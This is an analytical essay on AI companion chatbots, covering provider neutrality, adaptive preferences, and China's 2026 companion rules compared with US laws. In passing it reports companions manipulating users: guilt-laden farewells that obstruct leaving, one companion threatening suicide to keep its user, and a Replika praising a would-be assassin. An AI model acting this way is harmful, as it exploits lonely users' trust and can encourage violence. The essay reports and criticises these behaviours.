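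Users should be free to leave an AI companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that users have clear ways to delete memories or leave without guilt, and that the system express no jealousy, neediness or distress when they disengage. Adults would benefit from the same design.

A provider that steers users towards other people ought to check whether the steering works, and time in the app is the wrong measure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits to optimizing responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but shorter sessions don't prove that users are better off. With the farmer's permission, the companion could ask him the six Lubben questions every few months. If his use has fallen from 14 hours a week to 7 and he still spends only 3 with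 other people, the steering has mostly given him more time alone.

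## Whether a companion can stay neutral

A provider might decide that how the farmer divides his evenings is his own business. Its companion would encourage him neither to keep talking nor to visit his cousin. Political philosophers have long argued about whether a government can be neutral about how people live. They distinguish several kinds of neutrality, and a companion can be neutral in one sense but not in the others.

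### Aims, reasons and effects

The philosophers' debate is about whether a state should take sides between conceptions of the good, meaning people's ideas of what makes a life worth living. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote John Rawls's suggestion that a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". This is neutrality of aim. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), separates it from neutrality of justification and neutrality of effect. His definitions carry over to companions fairly easily:

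- Neutrality of aim: the provider doesn't try to make users spend more time with the companion, or more time with people.
- Neutrality of justification: the provider's reasons for a design don't include a judgement that one of those lives is better than the other.
- Neutrality of effect: users end up with the same balance between companion and people as they would have had on some baseline, such as having no companion.

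| Design | Aim | Justification | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolongs sessions, purely to sell more advertising | Not neutral | Neutral | Not neutral, if users see less of people |
| Ends every session after an hour, purely to save computing costs | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral, if users go out more |
| Suggests seeing a friend every Sunday because staff think friends matter, but every user ignores it | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |

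So far, a companion has counted as neutral if its provider has a neutral aim. Patten thinks tests of aims and reasons are too easy to pass. A government that establishes the majority's church only to strengthen its own authority would pass, though it plainly favours one religion. The companion that prolongs sessions for money passes the test of justification in the same way.

Neutrality of effect is hard to achieve because almost every policy helps some ways of life more than others. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought it was impossible and futile to attempt. Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, also doubted that anyone could be completely neutral, but thought neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

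Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment. He imagines a council that opens a field to any team sport. Softball players get their games, but cricket lovers are too few to form a team. The council has still treated both groups equally. A companion could likewise help users write to a friend as readily as it chats with them. The student would have plenty of friends to write to, but the farmer, like the cricket lovers, would have much less use for the same help.

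A company may not have to be neutral. Patten thinks fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals, but Fisher and colleagues think the principles of neutrality do extend to AI developers. Size seems to matter. A small app for people who want to make friends can openly take a side because anyone who dislikes that can go elsewhere, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users is harder to avoid. Fisher and colleagues also suggest neutrality through diversity, in which different systems lean different ways. This would work for the farmer only if he knew which way each system leaned and could take his history with him when he switched.

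### Why a provider might stay out of it

An adult who spends his evenings with a companion has usually thought more about his own life than the companion's designers have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out a common argument for neutrality, that respecting people means engaging their ability to respond to reasons. The state therefore shouldn't favour an ideal that some of them reasonably reject. Raz replies that respecting a person doesn't require respecting every view he now holds, since he can revise his views. If Raz is right, the companion could tell the farmer once why friends might matter to him and leave him to judge. Designing the app to steer him towards his cousin without his noticing would be much less respectful.

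A provider also knows very little about its users' social lives. It would know only that the shepherd with one brother and one old friend mentions two people in a year, and it couldn't tell from this that he wants nobody else. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who, if anyone, has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions. A company that earns money from the answer has a weak claim to that standing. And since the year-long studies haven't settled whether companions help or harm isolated people, even a provider with good values could push these users in a harmful direction.

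Another reason for neutrality is the fear of moralising. In 2020 Sixth Tone reported that Shen Hong, a systems scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had asked how XiaoIce should respond if a man expresses hatred of women after his girlfriend rejects him. XiaoIce's chief executive, Li Di, said, "We don't want Xiaoice to become a moral guardian". He didn't believe a system could educate people, and said the company could only make sure it didn't offend others.

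Li has a point, since few lonely men open a companion app to be told how to live. But his company was already influencing users in other ways. It screened their messages for signs of depression, and its designers measured success partly by how long conversations lasted. One user's conversation ran for more than 29 hours without a break. Li's statement describes neutrality of justification at most, because the company declined to judge how men should live but built a product to take up more of their time.

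Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, and this holds in Shen's example too. If a man rages about women and the companion just soothes him, his anger is the only view in the conversation. The companion could sympathise about the rejection and add that he can't judge other women by this one. That would be taking a side, but most friends would do the same without being called moral guardians.

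### The argument from defaults

Even a provider that wants to stay neutral has to decide what the companion remembers, whether it messages users first, how it says goodbye and what its training rewards.

Memory seems to matter little in most companion conversations. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,218 messages between ten people and a companion app, over up to 120 days. In a random sample of users' messages, only 3.4% depended on information outside the current thread. But small choices about memory changed how AI models replied. Models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the researchers labelled earlier messages "memories" rather than "earlier messages", even when the reply didn't need that information.

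A companion's memory can also hold people to choices they have since changed. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users about their companions' memory. One had asked for something iced to cool down, but the companion kept advising against cold drinks. If the farmer said in March that he was finished with people, and in June he mentions a wedding invitation, a companion that recalls March might talk him out of going. Guo and colleagues distinguish permission to keep a fact, to use it and to mention it. Separate permissions would give him more control, but somebody still has to decide which are on by default. How well a companion remembers can also depend on what the user pays, since Qian found that companion platforms often sell better memory as a premium feature.

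Behnam and colleagues found that the companion opened the exchange on 217 of the 430 days when users wrote anything. They can't tell how many of those users would have written anyway. A companion that never writes first seems closer to neutral, because the user decides whether to start a conversation. One of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed had turned off the companion's opening messages. But if nobody else writes to a man, turning them off removes the only greeting he gets all day.

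A plain goodbye is the easiest default to defend, since the user has just said he wants to leave. Yet many apps don't provide one. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the manipulative farewells in their audit were part of the apps' default behaviour, because they came so early in a conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a companion that threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Knox and colleagues propose a story in which the companion leaves for other activities or relationships, so that the user feels less guilty. This might help someone who is trying to leave, but it would also push out someone who isn't, and it depends on pretending that the companion has somewhere to go.

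Developers can't train a companion neutrally, because they must reward some replies over others. Rewarding long sessions favours the companion, while rewarding high ratings favours whatever pleases the user at the time. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, argues for tracking how users' lives go, with their consent, though it accepts that such measurement is difficult and needs strong privacy protection. Measuring well-being also requires some view of what it is. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would keep engagement as a goal but rank it below the user's best interests, which is sensible but not neutral.

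Some defaults influence very few users. In the conversations Behnam and colleagues studied, more than half of the companion's messages came with ready-made replies to tap, but only 33 of the users' 12,795 messages reproduced one. So although the argument from defaults shows that a provider can't avoid choosing, it doesn't establish how much each choice matters.

### Whether any setting leaves the balance untouched

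Whether a companion is neutral depends on the baseline. Compared with having no companion, it is neutral for the farmer only if the 14 hours a week he spends with it don't reduce his 3 hours with other people, and missing even one card game a week would reduce them.

If the baseline is the same companion with different settings, there is no obvious reason to choose one version over another. For example, turning off the messages a companion sends first reduces use compared with last month's version, which sent them, while leaving them on increases use compared with a version that never had them.

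The same setting also affects people differently. A message at seven on a Thursday evening might reach the student in a restaurant, where she ignores it, and the farmer while he is deciding whether to walk to the card game. If a new default gave nine users in ten an extra 10 minutes a week with other people and the tenth 90 minutes less, the average change would be zero, but the tenth user would lose half of his 3 hours.

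No single setting is likely to be neutral in effect for everyone. Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees is more useful to a provider. Saying goodbye plainly, waiting for the user to write and not rewarding long sessions would all bring a companion closer to neutrality than most of the apps De Freitas and colleagues audited.

### The fox and the grapes

Giving users what they say they want keeps a companion neutral only if those wants are independent of the users' circumstances. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes* to ask why we should judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them.

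Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster thought the fox irrational because his mind changes through a process he isn't aware of. This objection doesn't apply to someone who deliberately learns to want less, as the Stoics advised.

A companion could affect the farmer much like Couto's pill, which stops people from wanting close relationships. The provider could then truthfully report that the companion gives him everything he asks for.

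The philosopher Serene Khader warns against being too quick to assume that people have talked themselves out of wanting what they can't have. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. She denies that such preferences have to be irrational. Khader wrote about poor and oppressed women in the global South, but the reviewer thinks her arguments should apply to other deprived people.

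Khader thinks outsiders often misread deprived people's choices. They may assume that someone making the best of a bad situation is choosing what she wants most. They may overlook that she is giving up one good thing to protect another. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

All of these mistakes are possible if the 36-year-old man in Guizhou tells his companion that he no longer wants a wife. He may mean only that he won't go into debt for a bride price. He may have spent the money on his mother's treatment, or found that he likes living alone and eating at his brother's house on Sundays. Since many people flourish without a spouse, his preference probably doesn't meet Khader's first condition. A companion has little reason to revive a wish that he can hardly satisfy, and giving it up may have been a relief. It would be more worrying if he said he no longer wanted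 anyone's company, because he could still have friends.

A different case is a 31-year-old accountant in Shanghai who prefers her AI boyfriend to the men she meets. She isn't much like the fox who scorns the grapes he can't reach, because she can date men and has dated several. Qian attributes part of the demand among educated urban women to concern about domestic abuse and resistance to patriarchal family life. The accountant may be rejecting the terms men offer her rather than men in general. If so, better terms might change her mind, but her present choice is still reasonable.

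The market also influences her preference. As Qian points out, what people want from companions depends partly on what companies sell, and an app full of patient, attentive boyfriends may raise the standard she holds men to. A higher standard is good for her if it keeps her from marrying someone who mistreats her, but it could be bad if it leaves her impatient with anyone who is sometimes tired or busy.

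The bachelor and the accountant are both choosing from few options, which is a reason against pitying him as resigned and criticising her as fussy, or calling her choice free and his a symptom. Khader's reviewer asks why Khader would call a rational choice under bad conditions adaptive, since nothing is wrong with the preference itself. That objection seems right for both of these people. If so, the remedy would be more options, and a companion that worked on their feelings instead would be addressing the wrong problem.

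### Settled or resigned

Khader's third condition suggests that a settled preference can be told from a resigned one by whether it weakens when better options appear, as a resigned one should. The best evidence is therefore what people do when they get such an option. If 100 bachelors said they no longer wanted a wife, and 60 of them agreed to meet a widow who had asked about them, most of the 100 had probably given up hope of marrying but still wanted to. The accountant's preference for the app would pass this test if she met a man she liked, on terms she thought fair, and still preferred the app.

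Such chances are rare for the bachelor, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A man who took no interest in marriage at 20, when his classmates were courting, is unlikely to have talked himself out of it later. A settled preference is also more likely to rest on a reason like "I like my own company" than on "who would have me?" His answer should stay much the same whether he gives it at noon or midnight, on an ordinary day or after a cousin's wedding. The preference should also last through a few weeks without the companion, since the companion may be dulling his wish for anyone else.

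Contentment is poor evidence that a person's circumstances are good. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that people who have adapted to poor circumstances can report more well-being than those circumstances warrant.

None of this is conclusive, because a man who longs to marry might refuse to meet the widow for fear of another rejection, and a contented bachelor might agree out of politeness. As long as the evidence is unclear, the companion should take the man at his word without helping to make his view permanent. It can stop mentioning marriage, but it shouldn't agree that women are more trouble than they are worth.

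### Goals that the user sets

If a provider can't be neutral in effect and can't be sure which wants are settled, it could ask each user what the companion is for and let him change his answer. *Position* recommends this kind of explicit choice, with reversibility and transparency, as an answer to the charge of paternalism, but concedes that defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer people. A menu that begins with "make new friends" will lead users to different goals than one that begins with "have someone to talk to". The companion could reduce this influence by asking an open question first and offering a list only if the user is stuck.

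Users who don't act on their goals pose a harder problem. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) at first talked to a companion for about two hours, "but then it was the whole day". *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) includes a questionnaire item on whether users spend more time with their companion than they first intended.

Suppose the farmer sets two goals in January, to stop chatting at eleven and to play cards on Thursdays. Over the next four weeks he chats past eleven on 19 of 28 nights and misses three of the four games. His late-night chatting is weak evidence about whether he wants to play cards, though a provider could say that his behaviour shows what he really wants. As Khader's reviewer notes, choices only show how people rank the options they have. At half past eleven the card game is over, and he is choosing between the companion and lying awake.

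The goals might be wrong instead. Perhaps he set them to please his sister, or one of the players has been mocking him for being single. Enforcing them would then hold him to something he no longer wants, which would repeat the mistake with the iced drink.

The companion should therefore ask him about his goals in the afternoon, when he isn't in the middle of the conversation he meant to end. It could tell him about the 19 nights and the three games, and ask whether he wants to keep, change or drop each goal. He might keep the bedtime but drop the card game because of the man who mocks him.

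For the bedtime, he could choose between a reminder at a quarter to eleven and a companion that says goodnight at eleven. He could also decide in advance what counts as an exception, such as a night when he feels desperate. If he wants a firmer limit, he could agree that a change to a later bedtime takes effect the next day, while a change to an earlier one takes effect at once. Then he couldn't cancel the limit at five to eleven just because the conversation was going well.

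This arrangement puts what he wants in the afternoon ahead of what he wants at night, so it isn't neutral. It is defensible because he chose it and can end it by the next day. If he overrides the goodnight for two weeks in a row, the companion should ask again. If he then says he would rather talk until midnight, it should stop bringing up the time.

Some users will set a goal that worries the provider, such as talking only to the companion. The provider can serve much of that goal by having the companion answer whenever they write. It shouldn't have the companion run down other people to help users keep to the goal, because that would make it harder for users to change their minds.

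## Companions as a tool for public order and birth rates

The farmer chose his own bedtime and card games, but someone else could choose his companion's goals. A county government might pay for every bachelor's subscription and ask the provider to keep the men calm and at home. A ministry that wanted more births might ask for a companion that encourages users to go out and find a spouse.

### Whether surplus men threaten public order

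The political scientists Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer made the best-known case for fearing surplus men in *Bare Branches* (2004). The title translates a Chinese expression for men who will add nothing to the family tree. These men have no wife or children to lose, many move around for casual work, and they spend their time with other men like themselves. Hudson and den Boer argue that such groups are quicker to take risks and use force, and that governments afraid of them tend to become more authoritarian or send them to fight.

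One of Hudson and den Boer's examples is the Nien rebellion, which broke out in northern China in the 1850s. They say female infanticide had left about 129 men for every 100 women in the region. But floods and hunger had also ruined many families there, so we can't tell from this example how much the shortage of women contributed. Hudson and den Boer treat surplus men as aggravating other causes of conflict.

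Some statistical support comes from modern China. *Sex Ratios and Crime* (Edlund, Li and colleagues, 2013) compared provinces over time and found that a 1% rise in the ratio of men to women aged 16 to 25 went with about 3.4% more crime. On that estimate, a province whose ratio rose from 105 to 110 would have about 16% more crime. The paper attributed only about a seventh of the national rise in crime to the sex ratio.

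Evidence from other places often conflicts with this. Ryan Schacht, Kristin Rauch and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed the research in *Too many men: the violence problem?* (2014) and found no consistent link. Some studies found more violence where men outnumbered women, but others found less or no difference. They suggest that men can compete for scarce women by fighting rivals, but also by offering to be faithful and work hard, which women with many suitors can insist on. Where women are plentiful, more men may pursue several partners at once and fight over them.

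Schacht and two other colleagues later compared more than 3,000 American counties and found higher rates of violent crime where men were scarce. This doesn't prove that a surplus of men reduces violence, because violence also removes men through prison and early death. But the finding makes it hard to treat the sex ratio as a reliable warning of disorder.

The Guizhou survey doesn't fully support either side. The never-married men scored higher on aggression, but there was little violence in their villages and many of the men had suicidal thoughts, so they seem to have been a greater danger to themselves than to their neighbours.

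### The male sedation hypothesis

If sexless young men are prone to violence, incels commit surprisingly few attacks. Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men in online communities built around their failure to find a partner. The psychologists William Costello and David Buss tried to explain this in *Why Isn't There More Incel Violence?* (2023). Their male sedation hypothesis is that pornography, video games and social media pacify such men by giving them an imitation of sex, status and achievement.

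An AI partner would presumably be a stronger sedative, since it also provides affection. But Costello and Buss proposed the hypothesis without testing it, and incel attacks may be rare for other reasons. Serious violence is rare in almost any group, and many incels are depressed and withdrawn, which may make them less likely to attack anyone.

The best indirect evidence comes from a study of cinema audiences. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, by Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna (2009), compared American crime figures on days with larger and smaller audiences for violent films. For every extra million people who watched one, violent crime fell by 1.1% to 1.3% that evening. It also fell after midnight, when the films were over. Dahl and DellaVigna concluded that the films attracted young men who might otherwise have spent the evening somewhere violence was more likely, such as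 a bar.

This supports the idea that screens can reduce violence, but not that they do so by making men content. A man in a cinema can't start a fight in a bar, even if the film leaves him as angry as before. To test for sedation, researchers would have to find out whether men with AI partners are less aggressive on days when they don't use them. No such study seems to exist.

A virtual girlfriend can also encourage violence. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. One case is weak evidence of the average effect, but it is a reason to doubt that a companion designed to please a resentful man will reliably calm him.

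### Keeping men content for other people's sake

Suppose the hypothesis is right, and a county gives 1,000 bachelors a companion designed to pacify them. Without it, two of the men would seriously assault someone each year. If the companion prevents a quarter of such assaults, the county has one fewer every two years. That would matter a great deal to the person spared, and there would be little to object to if the companion were also good for the men. But 998 of them wouldn't have assaulted anyone in a given year, so it would be hard to justify a design that made their lives worse.

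Some designs that would suit the county would be bad for the men. If the companion prevents violence mainly by filling their evenings, the county should want long sessions and dependence. It would also have reason to keep the bachelors apart, since the danger Hudson and den Boer fear comes from unattached men gathering in groups. But the other bachelors are the farmer's best chance of friendship, so a companion built for his sake would suggest inviting two of them round to watch a match, which one built for public order might discourage.

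He may also have reason to be angry. Poor schooling helped to keep him single, and he could reasonably join his neighbours in complaining to the county about the school or the buses. A companion that soothed him out of complaining would protect officials from fair criticism. It would resemble Couto's pill, except that the people who prescribed it would benefit from his using it.

One test of such a scheme is whether it would still work if the men using it knew its purpose. Few men would confide in a companion if a notice on the screen said, "Your county pays for this so that you won't cause trouble." A scheme that works only if they don't know this depends on deceiving them.

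Public safety can still justify some limits on what a companion does. If a user describes a plan to hurt a particular woman, the system should refuse to help, try to talk him out of it and perhaps alert someone. But what one man says doesn't justify treating every unmarried man as a suspect, which would add to the stigma they already face.

### What China's rules require

China's government has written detailed rules for AI companions, though they don't mention surplus men. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

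The rules cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, teaching tools and the like, but only if these involve no sustained emotional interaction, so it is unclear whether the rules cover a general assistant that a man confides in every night.

Article 8 prohibits a provider from excessively pandering to users so as to induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. The Japanese translation and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) both join the parts of this ban with "and". If regulators have to prove all of them, the ban would protect a student with a dozen friends better than the XiaoIce user in Jiangxi who had nobody else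 to talk to, because he had no relationships to damage.

Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This is close to neutrality of aim. A company that wanted only revenue, and got it by keeping users up all night, could say it never aimed to replace their friends. Regulators would probably have to infer the goal from what the company measured and rewarded, which XiaoIce's designers, for example, published.

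Several other duties are more concrete:

- **Reminders.** Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them again with a pop-up or something equally noticeable if they show signs of dependence. Every user also gets a reminder to watch the time after each two hours of continuous use. (Latham & Watkins' table lists this among the measures for dependent users, but the article applies it to everyone.)
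- **Leaving.** When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not obstruct him by carrying on the conversation. This seems to rule out most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, including the hint that there is something left to say.
- **Crises.** If a user is in extreme distress, the system must try to calm him and encourage him to seek help. If his life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and contact his guardian or emergency contact.
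- **Minors.** Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers must identify minors and offer a mode with time limits and controls for parents.
- **Older people.** Providers must guide them in healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help.
- **Closure.** A provider must tell users in advance that it is ending a service or, if it can't, announce the closure promptly. The article sets no minimum period.

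The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to about $30,000. The farmer might bring in $22 a year, so a year's revenue from about 1,400 users like him would cover the largest fine. Companies have more to fear from regulators, who can shut a service down, and from app stores, which must check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments and can refuse to list them.

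### What changed from the draft

The regulator had published a draft on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation, so readers can compare the two versions.

| | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| User says he will kill himself | A human operator takes over the conversation, and the provider tries to reach his contacts | The provider intervenes and reaches his contacts, but the text mentions no human operator |
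| Who must give an emergency contact | Minors and older people | Users of any age, unless they give a guardian |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent needed for other services under 14 |
| Companions for older people | May not imitate their relatives or others close to them | No such ban |
| After two hours | Reminder to take a break | Reminder to watch the time |
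| Chat records | Users can delete them | Users can copy or delete them |
| Training on users' conversations | Needs separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

A reposted commentary, *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* (2026), calls the final rules "far more watered-down" than the draft and infers that regulators listened to industry. The description fits the provisions on training data and human operators, but the final rules are stricter for minors and add fines.

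For isolated adults, the most important loss is probably the human operator. A man with no friends who typed that he wanted to die would at least have reached a person. But employing enough trained operators would have been expensive, and some users might have stopped confiding in their companion if they knew a stranger could join the conversation.

Dropping the ban on imitating older users' relatives could help or harm those users. A widow might find comfort in a companion that talks like her late husband, or she might wait each evening for its next message instead of mourning him. The final rules leave that choice to her and the provider. They also encourage companions for older people and for supporting "particular groups", which the rules don't define but which could include unmarried farmers.

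### The closures of July 2026

Many users lost their companions when the rules arrived. Tencent removed a feature for making custom characters from its assistant Yuanbao in June. On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that a similar feature would close on 15 July, and the next day Alibaba announced that Qwen's human-like characters would be removed on 10 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao's users could read their old data until 15 October, while Qwen's would lose their conversations. Qwen's characters closed five days before users' right to copy their records came into force.

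*'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Li Linlin, 24, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and she never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Some users deleted the apps in protest or loaded their chat histories into other apps to try to bring their partners back. Others urged people to call the authorities and the companies to complain. Their grief resembles the reactions to earlier withdrawals of AI companions, but this time users could blame a government as well as a company.

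The rules didn't require ByteDance to delete Li's virtual boyfriend, although Fortune's headline said that Beijing had deleted the boyfriends. They ban virtual partners for minors, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* also reports, and Li was an adult. ByteDance could have kept her boyfriend running if it had checked users' ages, completed a safety assessment, and added the reminders and emergency contacts.

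Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments" as the reason. State media tied the closures to compliance with the rules, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, a repost of Stanciuc's article. Both explanations could be true, because removing a feature is one way to comply. ByteDance also kept a companion business. Its notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

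The companies probably had good commercial reasons to move companions out of their main apps. Checking millions of user-made characters would be a huge job, and children use general assistants too. An assistant without custom characters is also more likely to qualify for the rules' exemption for work and question-answering tools. So rules meant to make companions safer gave companies a reason to remove them from the apps where people already had them.

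It could also leave some isolated users with less protection. A man who loses his custom companion may go on confiding in the ordinary assistant. If regulators treat that assistant as exempt, its provider has no duty under these rules to remind him of the time or respond to a crisis.

The government is still partly responsible. It set the deadline, could have foreseen that companies would take the cheapest way to comply, and required no minimum notice or help with moving to another service. But it didn't order ByteDance to end an adult's relationship, and the company chose to offer Li a different app instead of a way to take her companion with her. She told the Associated Press that the new app wasn't the same.

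### Whether the aim is more births

Many Chinese people suspect that the government wants lonely women to have babies. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told Fu that an app gets banned if it absorbs women so much that they don't have children.

Some outside observers also link the rules to China's birth rate. *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan as saying that officials dislike the idea of many people having deep relationships with chatbots that "could take them out of the marriage market". Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026) summarises a similar Guardian report. Sheehan is interpreting officials' views from outside, and neither summary quotes an official saying that the rules are meant to raise the birth rate.

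The official explanations don't mention births. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that when the regulator published the rules, it cited harm to minors, information security, people's health and safety, and ethical problems. On the day the rules took effect, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) stressed emotional dependence and young people's retreat from real relationships. It cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. Two experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought suicides in the United States had worried Chinese regulators.

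Governments don't always state their motives, so the content of the rules is better evidence of them than the press releases. The rules leave romantic companions legal for adults and are strictest with minors, who are too young to marry under Chinese law. If officials mainly wanted more births, they would have had most reason to restrict romantic companions for women in their twenties and thirties. The government's wider AI plan also calls for faster development of companion products, which seems unlikely to encourage marriage.

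A defender of the suspicion could reply that someone who has a virtual boyfriend at 16 may never look for a real one as an adult. Huanqiu's state-media commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* comes closest to this argument, warning that virtual partners could weaken young people's social skills and leave them at a loss when they face emotional setbacks later. But it also warns of wasted study time, pornography and stolen data, which would concern most parents whatever they thought about the birth rate.

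The stated aims explain the text better than a plan to raise births does. Some officials may well also hope for more marriages, since people who retreat from real relationships are unlikely to marry. The closures don't establish whether raising births was a goal, because the decision to close was made by companies.

Restricting companions would probably do little for the birth rate. Suppose 5 million women lost an AI boyfriend and one in 100 of them married as a result. That would add 50,000 marriages in total, about 1% of the number China registered in the first nine months of 2026. The real effect could be smaller, because many women turn to AI boyfriends for reasons that would remain if the apps closed, such as the housework and emotional labour they expect to take on in marriage.

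The effect would be even smaller for rural bachelors, because giving up their companions wouldn't bring more women to their villages. A policy to raise births would therefore have to target mainly women, while a policy of using companions to keep people calm would target men. A government that pursued both would take companions away from professional women in Shanghai and give them to unmarried farmers in Guizhou, without asking either group what they wanted.

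A birth-rate policy is most objectionable when it shapes what a companion says to its user. The accountant might welcome help if she told her companion that she wanted children. But if it brought up marriage in every chat because a ministry had asked the provider to help raise the birth rate, it would be exploiting her trust. The farmer's companion would wrong him in the same way if it kept reviving his hope of a wife to help meet a national target.

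Rules against manipulation and dependence can be good for users whatever the motive behind them, but they don't give anyone company. Song said that when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age, AI gave her the support she needed. Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should not only curb misuse but also find ways to support people who seek comfort. For someone like Song, that might mean clubs for newcomers to the city.

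### California and New York

The two best-known American laws on AI companions focus on disclosure and self-harm. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires providers to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Providers must also have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a plan for dealing with suicidal thoughts too. For adults, it requires disclosure only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them.

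The American penalties could be larger than China's. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, so two days of violations could cost as much as the largest Chinese fine. Under SB 243, people can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them.

The commentary on AI boyfriends notes that Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, found parts of China's rules very close to a Californian law. The reminders and crisis procedures are alike. The main difference is that neither American law has a general ban on making adults emotionally dependent. A companion could beg a Californian who knew it was an AI to stay up another hour without breaking SB 243, although general consumer-protection law might still apply. In China, the same plea would probably be illegal if the user had already asked to leave.

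Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with the two American laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) and attributes such differences to two views of the user. According to Xin, American lawmakers treat a companion as a neutral tool and its user as a rational person who decides how close to get and accepts the consequences, so they intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and as members of a network of social relationships that the state should protect.

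The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. California gives minors extra protection because it doesn't expect them to choose like rational adults, and China lets adults choose a virtual partner. Much of the American legislation is also a response to particular deaths. A later report, *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), links the US controversy to young users' suicides and the lawsuits that followed. Lawmakers trying to prevent more such deaths would naturally write rules about self-harm, whatever they thought about rational choice.

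### What the laws assume about isolated adults

Suppose the farmer lived in New York and talked to his companion for two hours a night. He would see a notice at the start that the companion isn't human, which he already knows, and he would never reach the three-hour reminder. Unless he was suicidal, the law would require little more of his provider. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that an adult who knows he is talking to an AI and is in no immediate danger can look after himself. That approach respects his judgement, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a year of nightly conversation has changed it.

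In Guizhou, he would have more protection against a companion that tried to keep him talking or set him against his cousin. The Chinese rules do much less for a man who has already lost touch with everyone, because they don't require a provider to help him find company.

The rules also identify vulnerable users mainly by age. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise this reliance on a single criterion and propose adding users' mental state. That would cover a depressed 36-year-old man but not an isolated one in good mental health. Asking users directly about isolation would identify him, but a law requiring providers to classify users this way would create the same errors and privacy risks as any other profiling.

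The difference matters most in a crisis. An American provider has to refer a suicidal user to a service such as a helpline, which he can call even if he has no family. A Chinese provider has to contact the person the user named when he registered. That could save his life if the person is a brother who lives next door. It could also expose a gay man to the relatives he is hiding from, and he might keep quiet about his despair if he knew whom the provider would call. The rules don't specify what a provider should do when a user has nobody to name.
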